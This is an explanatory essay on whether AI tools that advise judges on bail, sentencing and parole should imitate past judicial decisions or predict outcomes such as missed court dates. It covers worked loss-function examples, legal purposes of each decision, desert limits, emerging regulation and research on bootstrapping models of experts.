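# Choosing the objective of an AI system that advises courts: copying judges or pursuing social outcomes

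## Court decisions, AI advice and the two kinds of objective

Many criminal courts in the United States consult a computed score before deciding whether to hold a person in custody. The tools that produce these scores advise judges and parole boards on bail, sentencing and parole. Their developers must choose whether the tools should reproduce judges' decisions or serve some result outside the courtroom, such as less crime or fewer missed court dates. The two aims can lead to opposite advice about the same person.

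In an invented example, police have arrested a 45-year-old woman for a serious assault. She has no criminal record and a settled address, and a judge must decide whether she waits for her trial at home or in jail. The court's files include 100 earlier defendants whose records match hers. Judges detained 70 of them and released 30, and three of those released missed a court date or were arrested again before their trial. Two advisory systems use these files, and both calculate correctly. The first estimates how likely judges are to detain her, gets 70 per cent, and advises detention. The second estimates how likely she is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released, gets about 10 per cent, and advises release.

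The disagreement can also run the other way. Nearly every judge might release a 20-year-old man who is charged with shoplifting and has skipped several earlier hearings, even though he is likely to skip the next one. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) describes a study of New York bail cases in which both patterns appear.

### Bail, sentencing and parole

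At a bail hearing, a judge decides where an accused person will wait until the case ends. The judge can release the person without conditions, release them on conditions such as a money deposit or regular check-ins, or order pretrial detention, which keeps them in jail until the court decides the case. No one has yet proved the charge, and the judge has limited information: the charge, the police account behind it, the person's criminal record, and what the lawyers have learned about the person's home and work. Many American courts also use a score called the Public Safety Assessment at this stage. Fresno County's short guide to the score, *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, presents it as one more thing for the judge to consider, alongside the lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances.

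Sentencing follows a conviction. By then the judge has the facts that a trial established or the defendant admitted, often a report on the defendant's background, and sometimes a statement from the victim. The judge chooses the kind of punishment and, if it is prison, usually sets the length or a range of lengths.

Parole is supervised release from prison before the full sentence has run. The decision is usually made by a board rather than a judge, and the board has information that no court had earlier, such as the prisoner's conduct in prison, completed courses, and plans for housing and work. The law also gives each type of decision its own purposes, so a target that suits one may make little sense for another. For example, a missed court date matters a great deal in decisions before trial but hardly at all in parole decisions.

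### From court records to advice

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes the process with a few symbols, slightly simplified here. x stands for the recorded facts of a case, such as age, charges and prior record. D stands for the judge's decision, with D = 1 for detention and D = 0 for release. Y stands for what happens next. In the bail example, Y = 1 if the released person misses court or is rearrested, and Y = 0 otherwise.

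Most systems that predict D or Y from x use supervised learning. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) explains this as training a model to find and respond to patterns in labelled data. The label, or training target, is what the model should predict. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from its label, and training adjusts the model to make the total loss as small as possible.

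The 100 earlier defendants show what this does. They all have the same x, so the model must give them all the same prediction, p. Let the loss be the squared difference between label and prediction. If the label is D, the total loss is

70(1 − p)² + 30p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.7, the share whom judges detained. If the label is Y, only the 30 released defendants count, because the others had no chance to miss court. The total loss is then

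3(1 − p)² + 27p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.1. The files, the model and the method are the same in both cases. Only the column that serves as the label has changed. (The second figure also rests on a large assumption, that the 70 detained defendants would have behaved like the 30 released ones.)

Someone has to choose a rule that turns a prediction, such as 0.7 or 0.1, into advice, and that choice is separate from the choice of target. For a system that predicts Y, the usual rule is a detention threshold, the predicted risk above which the system advises detention. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the system would advise releasing the woman in the example, but lowering the threshold to 5 per cent would change the advice to detention without any retraining. The rule can also vary for a system that predicts D. The system would advise detention if the rule is "advise what most judges would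 do", but release if the rule is "advise release if at least a quarter of judges would grant it".

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the threshold as a normative matter that data cannot settle. They ask, for instance, whether a 35 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether violent crimes call for a lower cut-off than others. Different people often choose what a tool predicts and what to recommend at each score. The designers of the PSA picked the events it predicts, but Fresno County explains that each jurisdiction may write its own recommendations to go with the scores. A review of the scores alone therefore does not cover the recommendations.

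Here, a system's objective means what its makers build it to achieve. It includes both the quantity the system predicts in training and the rule that turns predictions into advice. An imitation objective rewards a system for reproducing judges' decisions. Such a system is built around a predicted judge, a model that estimates how likely judges are to release or detain a given defendant. An outcome objective rewards a system for a result in the world, such as fewer crimes or fewer missed court dates. It is normally built around a risk assessment, a score for the chance of a future event such as rearrest or failure to appear (missing a required court date after release).

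D reflects more than the information in the file. Judges also see things that never reach it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a show of remorse and a gang tattoo. They also allow for noise, meaning fatigue or a defendant's demeanour, which can sway a judge but is little help in predicting the future. Judges may also weigh aims other than forecasting, such as deterrence and retribution. A model that learns from D combines many judges' forecasts, values and noise into one number, and a reader can't tell from that number how much each contributed. Y contains none of the judges' values, although choosing which events count as Y is itself a value judgment. Any weight a court wants to give to liberty or punishment must therefore be added through the rule or by the judge who reads the score.

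### Specification

AI safety researchers use the term "specification" for the difficulty of stating what a system should aim at. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace this worry, which is older than the term, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a task should first make sure that its built-in aim is "the purpose which we really desire".

Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023), in *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, apply this idea to courts. They consider a system that, by Winter's earlier definition, matches or surpasses human decision-making in every domain relevant to judging. They ask how to align such a system with goals and values in general, using two considerations from AI safety research, specification and assurance. They set aside the question of why it should have particular goals, such as fairness or nondiscrimination.

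*Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial*, the journal editors' summary of the argument (Ross, Egler and Bastian, 2023), attributes the difficulty to conflicts between values. Scholars broadly agree on what courts should stand for, including procedural fairness, equal treatment and public trust. But they have not worked out, in enough detail to build a system, what it should do when two of these values conflict. Winter and colleagues want clear guidelines for such conflicts because a system without them may produce decisions that are morally, politically or legally unacceptable.

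The problem arises even for a score that a clerk could add up by hand. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes earlier pretrial tools that drew on data from several jurisdictions. Each tool assessed two risks, new criminal activity and failure to appear, but merged them into a single raw score. A defendant who tends to forget appointments and a defendant who tends to commit burglaries could therefore get the same score, though a text-message reminder might be enough for the first. Reporting the two risks separately, as the PSA does, is a decision about specification. Arizona Courts' *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) adds arrest for a violent offence to the events covered.

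Assurance concerns what happens after someone has written the objective down. Ross and colleagues list four assurance mechanisms. Verifiability is the ability to assess how far a system's development and use fit the judiciary's values. Transparency and interpretability concern whether people can understand how the system works and how it reaches a decision. Interruptibility is the ability to stop or alter unwanted behaviour. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that American courts use, already fails part of this list because it has only limited documentation of its inner workings, and outsiders have had to reconstruct its method from its results.

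### What courts use in 2026

Most of the tools in use are simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA combines nine factors. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, and to have been rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. Its developer, Arnold Ventures, used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Reconstructions of COMPAS suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. The LSI-R, one of the most common instruments worldwide for sentencing and probation, is a checklist-style assessment from the 1990s whose form came from criminological theory and earlier research.

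These scores are widely used. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties, including El Dorado County, California, which joined in 2026. An undated count by Mapping Pretrial Injustice, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, found that 11 entire states and another 178 counties used one of the common national tools, such as the PSA and COMPAS.

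These tools are moderately accurate. Researchers often report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to fail than to one who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. A second review found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies with more than 500 people.

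Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which has used a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees. They suggest that such models are rare because they are opaque, and perhaps also because of the data. A file with little more than age, charges and criminal history may not contain the intricate patterns that these models are good at finding.

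All of these tools predict some version of Y. Scholars have given imitation more attention. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, observes that much of the writing on AI and law is about whether machines could reproduce the reasoning and outcomes of the present system. Assistants that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now reaching courts, and they are closer to imitation than the tools above.

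The best-documented trial is in California. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, so far in civil cases. The contract, worth roughly $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions, including on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. In Riverside County, under a $10,000 agreement, seven civil and probate attorneys have access to the tool and use it chiefly for research memos. When the company asked the Riverside court which criminal matters to look at, the suggestions included parole revocation,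 the decision to send a released person back to prison.

No one in either county has described the tool as a predicted judge. Los Angeles says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those standards are still about how closely the tool's work resembles good professional work within the court, and they don't measure what happens to anyone afterwards. The court also says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract permits live cases. The obvious way to assess the tool on a decided motion is to compare its output with the judge's ruling, so the tool could end up with an imitation objective without anyone having chosen it. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but as of May 2026 it had published no results, and the court said any real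 deployment was months or years away.

The British government also plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England*). Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, consider judges' current options unsatisfactory and propose a secure test environment controlled by the judiciary.

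### Advising a judge and replacing one

In all of these uses a human still makes the decision. The New Mexico validation study warns against substituting the PSA for case-by-case judgment, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use D for a human choice, whether or not a machine has offered advice. Winter distinguishes AI that supplements judges from AI that replaces them, and considers replacement a serious long-term possibility with risks for judicial independence. He cites a survey in which legal scholars expected AI to do almost 30 per cent of judicial decision-making within 25 years.

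Replacing judges with a machine looks easier under some theories of law than others. Winter points to Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who wrote in 1897 that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If Holmes was right, accurate predictions of judges' decisions come close to being statements of the law. But once a machine has replaced the judges, it has only its own decisions left to predict.

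A system that replaces the judge needs an objective that includes everything the decision is meant to serve, because no judge is there to add what is missing. A system that only advises the judge can have a narrower objective. A risk assessment, for example, uses a defendant's job only to forecast the event it predicts, so its score leaves out the harm that detention would do to that job or to the defendant's children. A judge can in principle take that harm into account, although whether judges do so is an empirical question. Advice that predicts what a judge would decide needs a different kind of care, because it already includes the weight that past judges gave to the seriousness of the charge. A judge who treats this advice as a neutral starting point, and then adds a further margin because the charge is serious, counts the seriousness twice.

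## What the law says each decision is for

Jurisdictions differ on whether a bail judge may consider the seriousness of a charge. The New York bail study that Winter describes used arrests from 2008 to 2013, when state law let judges hold a newly accused person only because of the risk that the person would not return to court. New York's Criminal Procedure Law listed facts for judges to consider in assessing that risk, including work, family ties, criminal record, earlier missed hearings, the strength of the evidence and the sentence that might follow a conviction. A serious charge was relevant because the prospect of a long sentence gives a defendant a reason to flee. A judge who held a defendant because he seemed dangerous was going beyond the statute. Legislators overhauled the bail rules in 2019 and amended them in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but throughout they kept return to court as the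 purpose and added no general ground of dangerousness.

In many other places, bail decisions are also meant to protect the public. Under the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, a judge may detain a defendant if no conditions of release would reasonably assure the person's appearance in court and the safety of other people. The Act allows this only in certain kinds of cases, and prosecutors who rely on danger must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) because it saw this detention as a way to prevent harm, not as punishment, which would be unconstitutional before a conviction. New Jersey lets judges consider whether a defendant will miss court, endanger others, or obstruct the case, for instance by threatening a witness.

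The difference changes the training label. In the example of the 45-year-old woman, the 10 per cent risk came from three of the 30 released defendants. Suppose only one of the three missed court and police rearrested the other two. Both kinds of event bear on a federal judge's decision, but only the missed court date bears on a New York judge's, so the relevant risk there falls to 1/30, or about 3 per cent. With a detention threshold of 5 per cent, a system trained on the combined label would advise jail, and one trained on missed court dates alone would advise release. If some New York judges quietly detained people for dangerousness, a model trained to predict judges' decisions would learn that ground along with the lawful ones.

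Sentencing serves several purposes. Federal law requires a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to give just punishment, deter crime, protect the public from the defendant and provide training or treatment. Just punishment is the aim of retribution, the idea that a penalty should match the seriousness of the offence, while training and treatment belong to rehabilitation. Congress did not rank these aims. It also told judges to avoid unwarranted differences between the sentences of similar defendants. This is the clearest legal support for imitating judges, because it makes what other judges have done a lawful consideration. The same concern lay behind the federal sentencing guidelines, which go back to a 1984 statute. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) describes their central device, a table of 258 boxes from which a judge reads off the severity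 of a sentence.

The law may allow a purpose for one part of a criminal sentence but not for another. In *Tapia v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not lengthen a prison term so that the prisoner can complete a treatment programme.

Parole boards weigh a different mix of aims. New York's Executive Law directs the board to consider whether the prisoner would obey the law after release, whether release fits the welfare of society, and whether it would make the crime look so minor as to undermine respect for the law. In *King v. New York State Division of Parole* (1993), a state appeal court threw out a refusal of parole partly because a board member had brought in personal views about the right penalty for murder. If a model were trained to copy the board's past decisions, that refusal would count as a correct answer.

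| Decision | Permitted goals | Forbidden considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, New York | Return to court | Danger to the public as a separate ground; punishment |
| Pretrial release, federal courts | Return to court; safety of other people | Punishment |
| Sentencing, federal courts | Retribution, deterrence, protection of the public, rehabilitation | Extra prison time for the sake of rehabilitation |
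| Parole, New York | A law-abiding life after release; welfare of society; respect for the law | A board member's own view of the right penalty for the crime |

Discrimination law applies to every row. Winter distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A list of a model's inputs is enough to reveal direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination can result from using a postcode, a level of education or a credit rating, and Winter says it is lawful only if the criterion is a necessary and appropriate means to a legitimate aim. Which aims count as legitimate depends on the goals the law permits for the decision. If a postcode helped to predict rearrest but not missed court dates, a New York bail tool would have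 no lawful aim to justify using it.

A reoffending score is relevant to only some of the purposes of a sentence. The others are omitted payoffs, goals that the decision should serve but the system's objective leaves out. Pruss argues that courts which use predictive features unrelated to past crimes, such as demographic data, to set sentences implicitly treat crime control as the purpose of punishment. That seems too strong for a judge who consults the score only when considering public protection, but it is fair for a court where crime control is the only purpose with a score and that score gets most of the attention.

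### Three views of judging

A statute can list goals without specifying how a judge should reason from them to a ruling. Theories of law differ on how judges should do this, and each theory seems at first to favour a particular objective for the AI system.

Holmes's definition of law as a prophecy of what courts will do describes law as a lawyer's client needs to know it, so it supports imitation less than it seems to. Predicting a judge's ruling would help a defence lawyer a good deal, but it would help the judge much less. If she asks whether the law allows her to detain someone, she learns nothing about the law from a prediction that she will probably do so. H. L. A. Hart made a similar objection in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that judges treat legal rules as reasons for deciding one way, which is partly why observers can predict their rulings.

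Holmes did not draw this inference himself. In "The Path of the Law", the same 1897 lecture, he complained that judges had neglected "their duty of weighing considerations of social advantage", which is closer to an outcome objective. Prediction still has one proper use in court. Higher courts bind a trial judge, so a forecast of what an appeal court would do with her ruling is relevant to her decision. A system that makes this forecast would need appeal rulings as its training labels, since other trial judges' decisions would be a poor substitute.

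The legal realists, a school of the early twentieth century, looked for the law more in what judges do than in what the books contain. Modern experiments give some support to realism as a description of judging. Pruss reports one by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), who gave American federal judges fictitious cases that varied in the strength of the precedents and the appeal of the defendant. The defendant's legally irrelevant traits predicted the rulings better than the precedents did, although the judges' written reasons cited only legal principles. An AI that accurately predicted judges' rulings would respond to those traits wherever the case file recorded them. Copying judges therefore looks like a worse way to follow the law the more accurately realism describes them.

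Instrumental views treat law as a means to ends outside it, such as safety or welfare, and judge it by its results. They seem to favour an outcome objective, but they don't settle which outcome. A New York bail system designed to reduce crime, for example, would pursue a goal that the legislature chose not to accept as a ground for detention. Someone who cares only about results may still want judges to apply fixed rules, because rules let people plan and because judges who pursue good results case by case make mistakes. Such a person might prefer a system that applied the statute strictly, even where departing from it would prevent a crime.

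Ronald Dworkin held, in Pruss's summary, that a judge should interpret the law so as to make it the best it can be while staying consistent with what came before. He rejected both the idea that judging is mechanical and the idea that judges simply choose. Past decisions matter a great deal on this view, but a judge may conclude that some of them were mistakes. In the case of the 45-year-old woman, such a judge would ask whether any principle could justify the 70 detentions. An imitation objective gives each of those rulings full weight, but they may deserve little if the best explanation for them is that judges reacted to the word "assault", and if the law reserves punishment for people a court has convicted.

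Dworkin also thought that judges should decide on the basis of rights and leave general social goals to legislatures. This is an argument against having the system pursue a social outcome that its designer alone chose. It is a weaker argument against pursuing a goal that the legislature wrote into the bail statute, since a judge who applies that statute has to estimate the risk somehow. The court's files don't record which decision was best justified, which is Dworkin's own target.

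Pruss thinks that risk tools clash with Dworkin's account because they give the same recommendation whenever the recorded facts are the same and can't reinterpret a rule when the world changes. This criticism fits a tool whose output settles the case. It applies less to a score that helps with one disputed fact and leaves the judge to interpret the statute, and Pruss accepts that the matter depends on how far scores sway decisions. Winter suggests that a sufficiently advanced system might do Dworkin's kind of reasoning, combining background values with concrete interpretation, at least as well as people do. He also cites a global survey in which law professors' views on the role of moral reasoning in judging had no significant effect on how much of the work they would give to AI.

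### Right results and right reasons

Even if a system always gave the same answer as an excellent judge, some lawyers would object that a legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right result, and that a model that relies on correlations has no legal rationale. A judge releases a defendant because the state has shown no good ground for holding her, while the model estimates a low risk that she will miss court because most people with similar files returned.

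Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, gives this worry its broadest form. He calls problems such as accuracy, bias and transparency "easy" because people can at least imagine what would solve them. The "hard" problem is whether law that machines produce or substantially shape keeps its legitimacy, even if they copy human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery thinks a ruling's authority may depend on people deliberating together and exercising first-person moral judgment, whereas nobody minds whether a person or a robot performed a successful operation. He also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine wrote it.

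Winter responds that a judge's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal how the judge reached a decision, and that people often invent respectable reasons after the fact. The experiment with federal judges fits this description well. But the argument only lowers the standing of human rulings and doesn't provide a reason for the model's output.

A better reply is that New York's bail statute requires a judge to estimate whether a defendant will return to court. Correlations are ordinary evidence about future events, and judges also rely on them when they reason that people with jobs and settled addresses usually come back. The score can supply the estimate while the judge explains that she is releasing the defendant because the law allows detention only for flight risk and this defendant's risk is low. This reply works for a system that predicts the outcome specified in the statute, but not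 for one that predicts what judges would do, because "most judges would detain her" is not a statutory ground. It also doesn't work for a system that drafts the ruling, since the system would then supply the reasons as well.

### Desert as an upper limit

This reply covers only part of a sentencing decision, because judging how much punishment someone deserves is not a matter of forecasting. Suppose that, for the 20-year-old shoplifter, a year in prison would prevent more thefts than a week would, and five years would prevent more still. A system that only minimises crime would keep adding time as long as each extra month prevented more crime. Retributivists object that most of those five years would punish him for thefts he has not committed.

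On one influential view, desert works as a ceiling, and below it a judge may pursue other aims. Let s be the length of the sentence, C(s) the amount of crime expected after it, and d the longest sentence that the offence deserves. The system should then

minimise C(s), subject to s ≤ d.

With a ceiling on punishment, no fall in crime can justify punishing someone more than they deserve. If the system instead counted undeserved punishment as one harm in the total, a large enough fall in crime could always outweigh it.

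Critics say that desert is too vague to set a ceiling on sentences, since no one can show that a burglary deserves three years rather than four. But even a vague ceiling can rule out extreme sentences, such as five years for shoplifting. A more basic objection comes from people who think punishment is justified only by the harm it prevents. They see no reason to accept avoidable crimes for the sake of desert. But they have to explain why it would be wrong to punish an innocent person when that would deter enough others. Most answer that such a practice would do more harm than good in the long run, so the protection they offer innocent people depends on that being true.

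Legal systems differ in how strictly they limit a sentence to what the offender deserves. Canada's Criminal Code makes it a fundamental principle that a sentence be proportionate to the gravity of the offence and the offender's degree of responsibility. The United States Constitution sets a much looser limit. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs, and it accepted the state's interest in keeping repeat offenders away from the public. A designer who wants a desert-based limit in a system for American courts will therefore have to find it mainly in statutes and guidelines.

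The ceiling is also hard to learn from data. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, compares sentencing with weather forecasting. A model can learn to predict rain because anyone can check whether it rained, but there is no such check for whether a past sentence was just. Thomsen also argues that courts systematically punish too much, so a model trained on their sentences would at best repeat the injustice more consistently. That courts punish too much is open to dispute, but even without that claim, anyone who trains a model to imitate past sentences needs some reason to think that most of them were deserved.

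Thomsen would instead have people program a theory of just sentencing by hand and leave judges to decide inputs such as whether mitigating circumstances exist. Because theories disagree, he proposes choosing the sentence with the highest expected moral value, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be right. If a theory that recognises no upper limit on punishment has some weight, a large enough gain by its standards could push the sentence above the ceiling set by what the offender deserves.

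### Who may set the objective

Whoever chose those weights would be making penal policy. In practice, legislatures name the goals and courts interpret them. With a tool such as the PSA, the developer and local jurisdictions settle the rest of the objective.

Vendors have the weakest claim to choose the system's objective. COMPAS is a trade secret, and Winter reports that more than 20 American jurisdictions use it in bail and sentencing. He does not object to courts buying tools from companies, but he finds it highly questionable when this leaves citizens unable to assess how their courts work. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man with a high COMPAS score argued that the tool's secrecy had denied him due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim because the score was not the sole basis for the sentence. It also held that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison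 someone or for how long, so on paper the vendor's objective does not affect the severity of the sentence.

An agency can choose the system's objective before it deals with a vendor. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* offers American agencies a procedure in which they first define the problem, then classify the system's risks and check for prohibited uses, and then begin procurement. The procedure encourages documented approval at a checkpoint after each phase, so there should be a record of who accepted the objective. But an agency still needs authority to make value judgments. Voters might expect an elected official to decide how much risk of a missed hearing justifies a week in jail.

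An outcome objective makes it easier for elected politicians to influence court decisions, because a legislature can write a target event and a threshold into a statute. Winter worries most about power shifting from courts to legislatures when advanced systems replace judges. He expects a court without human judges to have less democratic legitimacy. Legislators would then feel entitled to issue more specific rules, leaving the court with less discretion and eventually less independence. Voters would blame legislators for unpopular rulings, and even politicians who believed in independent courts might give in to the pressure. Advisory tools leave the judge in place, so the effect should be weaker, but a statutory threshold that judges rarely depart from would still move some power to the legislature.

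Winter also sees a democratic benefit, which he calls transparency of options. When a system predicts outcomes, officials can simulate what would happen to crime, detention and racial disparities under different rules, and publish the results. Citizens could then see the trade-offs of a lower detention rate and judge their representatives accordingly, whereas at present everyone has to rely on intuition. Winter suspects that this openness may matter more to a democracy than being able to read a judge's explanation in each case.

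The gain depends on how voters use the figures. Thomsen thinks the most important challenge to automated sentencing is penal populism, the political pull towards harsher punishment. He considers automated sentencing desirable in theory but doubts whether societies should attempt it. Winter himself describes independent courts as an ally of minorities against the "tyranny of the majority", and people accused of crimes are rarely popular. Publishing the trade-offs is therefore safer where a simple majority can't vote away limits such as the rules that people be punished only as much as they deserve and treated equally.

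### What recent rules and statements would allow

Most recent official statements concern who decides and how openly, and few address what an AI system should aim for. The judiciary of England and Wales will allow AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions, according to a position statement reported by Scottish Legal News. Avery recounts that Sir Colin Birss, who issued the statement, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise an area of law he already knew and put the answer in a judgment. The statement's principle does not rule out a system that predicts what judges would decide or one that assesses risk, as long as a judge makes the decision.

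D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, would go much further. Jha's *Bail can't be based on probability scores* reports a speech of 28 November 2026 in which he proposed five tests for AI in courts. Humans must keep control of judicial decisions, and courts must not use AI probability scores where personal liberty is at stake. Courts must also tell litigants when they use AI, make sure the technology reaches people without digital access, and protect sensitive data. Under his proposal, courts should not use a tool that fails any test. Read literally, the ban on scores excludes both systems in the example of the 45-year-old woman, since a 70 per cent chance that judges would detain her and a 10 per cent chance that she would fail on release are both probability scores. Courts could still use research and administrative tools. The tests have no legal force, but under them a better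 objective would not make such a score acceptable.

No Canadian government has enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts, according to a Law Commission of Ontario finding quoted in So's *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (2026). Canadian courts already use AI to help write judgments, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The same article reports that the Commission consulted more than 1,400 people before publishing its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), in October. The report's 29 recommendations include provincial legislation with a precautionary principle, mandatory risk categories, impact assessments, continuous auditing and guarantees of judicial independence. The Commission's *Project Overview* adds a public registry of AI systems and a dedicated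 supervisory body. In its summary, the Commission does not choose between copying judges and pursuing social outcomes, but an impact assessment would be a natural place to make a court defend its choice.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, but the main ones for courts do not apply yet. It classes as high-risk any system that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Their technical documentation must also describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", which is close to a legal duty to state the objective. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. As worded, the ban concerns forecasts of offending, so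 it can cover some systems with outcome objectives but not a model that predicts judges' decisions.

Until December 2027, the provider of a bail or sentencing tool has no duty under the EU's AI Act to document what the tool optimises for. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act that June, and the Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for court systems now start on 2 December 2027 and are otherwise unchanged. The whole Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen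 Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the changes mainly gave Brussels more time.

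## Training a system to reproduce judges' decisions

To build a system that imitates judges, a developer can collect past cases from the records courts already keep, label each case with its ruling, train a model to predict the rulings with as little error as possible, and turn the model's output into advice. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, took all but the last of these steps for bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They wanted to understand the county's magistrates and did not propose to replace them, but anyone building an advisory tool would face the same choices.

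The county's data for 2020 to 2025 covered 531,921 cases. The researchers kept 22,361 after dropping duplicates, records with missing values, cases that magistrates had settled without a hearing, and some others. A tool trained on the remaining cases would suit only the kinds of case that go to a hearing.

Magistrates at these hearings choose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and a secured bond, which requires payment before release. The label was 1 for a personal bond, which 17.5 per cent of cases received, and 0 otherwise. It omits the bond amount and any supervision conditions. Magistrates sometimes granted personal bonds to defendants with immigration holds because they expected the immigration authorities to deal with them. A model trained on the label alone would associate immigration holds with release but have no information about the magistrates'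 reason.

As with the 100 earlier defendants, fitting moves the prediction to the share whom judges detained, so a tool that advises detention when the prediction is above one half repeats the majority's ruling. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus (2020) stress that training on rulings has a practical advantage because every decided case has one. A model of rulings therefore avoids the problem of selective labels. A model that predicts whether defendants will return to court does face this problem, because that outcome is observed only for defendants who were released.

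### Why the copy resembles an average judge

Take defendants with identical files, and let p_j be the share of them that judge j detains. It can be split into three parts:

p_j = r + s + b_j.

Here r is the share that an error-free court would detain, s is an error shared by all the judges, and b_j is judge j's own leaning, which averages zero across judges. If the court assigns cases to judges at random and the model does not know which judge decided each case, the prediction that minimizes squared loss is the average of all the p_j, which is r + s. Averaging cancels out the individual leanings and the effects of mood and fatigue, but the shared error s remains however much data the developer collects.

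Suppose ten judges each saw ten of the 100 defendants. Five judges detained nine each and the other five detained five each, which gives the 70 detentions in the example. The model predicts 70 per cent for everyone, so the advice about the 45-year-old woman no longer depends on which judge is sitting that day. But if all ten judges overreact to the word "assault", the 70 per cent includes that overreaction. Judges who always followed the majority rule would also detain all 100 such defendants instead of 70.

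Psychologists have studied copies of this kind for decades under the name judgmental bootstrapping. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, defines it as turning an expert's rules into a quantitative model by regressing the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. Henry Wallace suggested something similar in 1923 for people who judged corn. Surprisingly, the copy often forecasts better than the expert.

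Dawes reviewed the early experiments in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, psychology students at the University of Illinois forecast other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and a linear model fitted to each forecaster's predictions was more accurate than the forecaster. In another, models beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved 43 loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time on average, and their models 72 per cent. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, most of the models were more accurate than the officers.

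Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that shows when this works. Let r_a be the correlation between a person's forecasts and what happened. Then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_s²)·√(1 − R_e²).

R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the recorded facts can predict the outcome. R_s measures how consistently the person's forecasts follow a weighted sum of those facts with the person's own weights, and G is the correlation between the two sums. C measures whether the person's departures from their own sum reflect information about the outcome that is missing from the recorded facts. A model of the person is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1, the second term becomes zero, and the model's accuracy is G·R_e.

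With G = 0.8, R_e = 0.5 and R_s = 0.7, a judge with no extra knowledge (C = 0) has an accuracy of 0.28, and the model of that judge has an accuracy of 0.40. If the judge notices useful things that are not in the file, and C is 0.3, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.47, which is higher than the model's. Bootstrapping therefore improves accuracy when a judge's departures from routine are mostly noise.

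Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies and found that models of people's judgments were more accurate overall than the people themselves, with no clear difference between experts and novices. But the gain varied between studies. In one study close to the work of a parole board, nine psychologists and nine case managers forecast which of 33 prisoners would be violent in their first six months in prison. Replacing these forecasters with models of them changed accuracy by 0.00.

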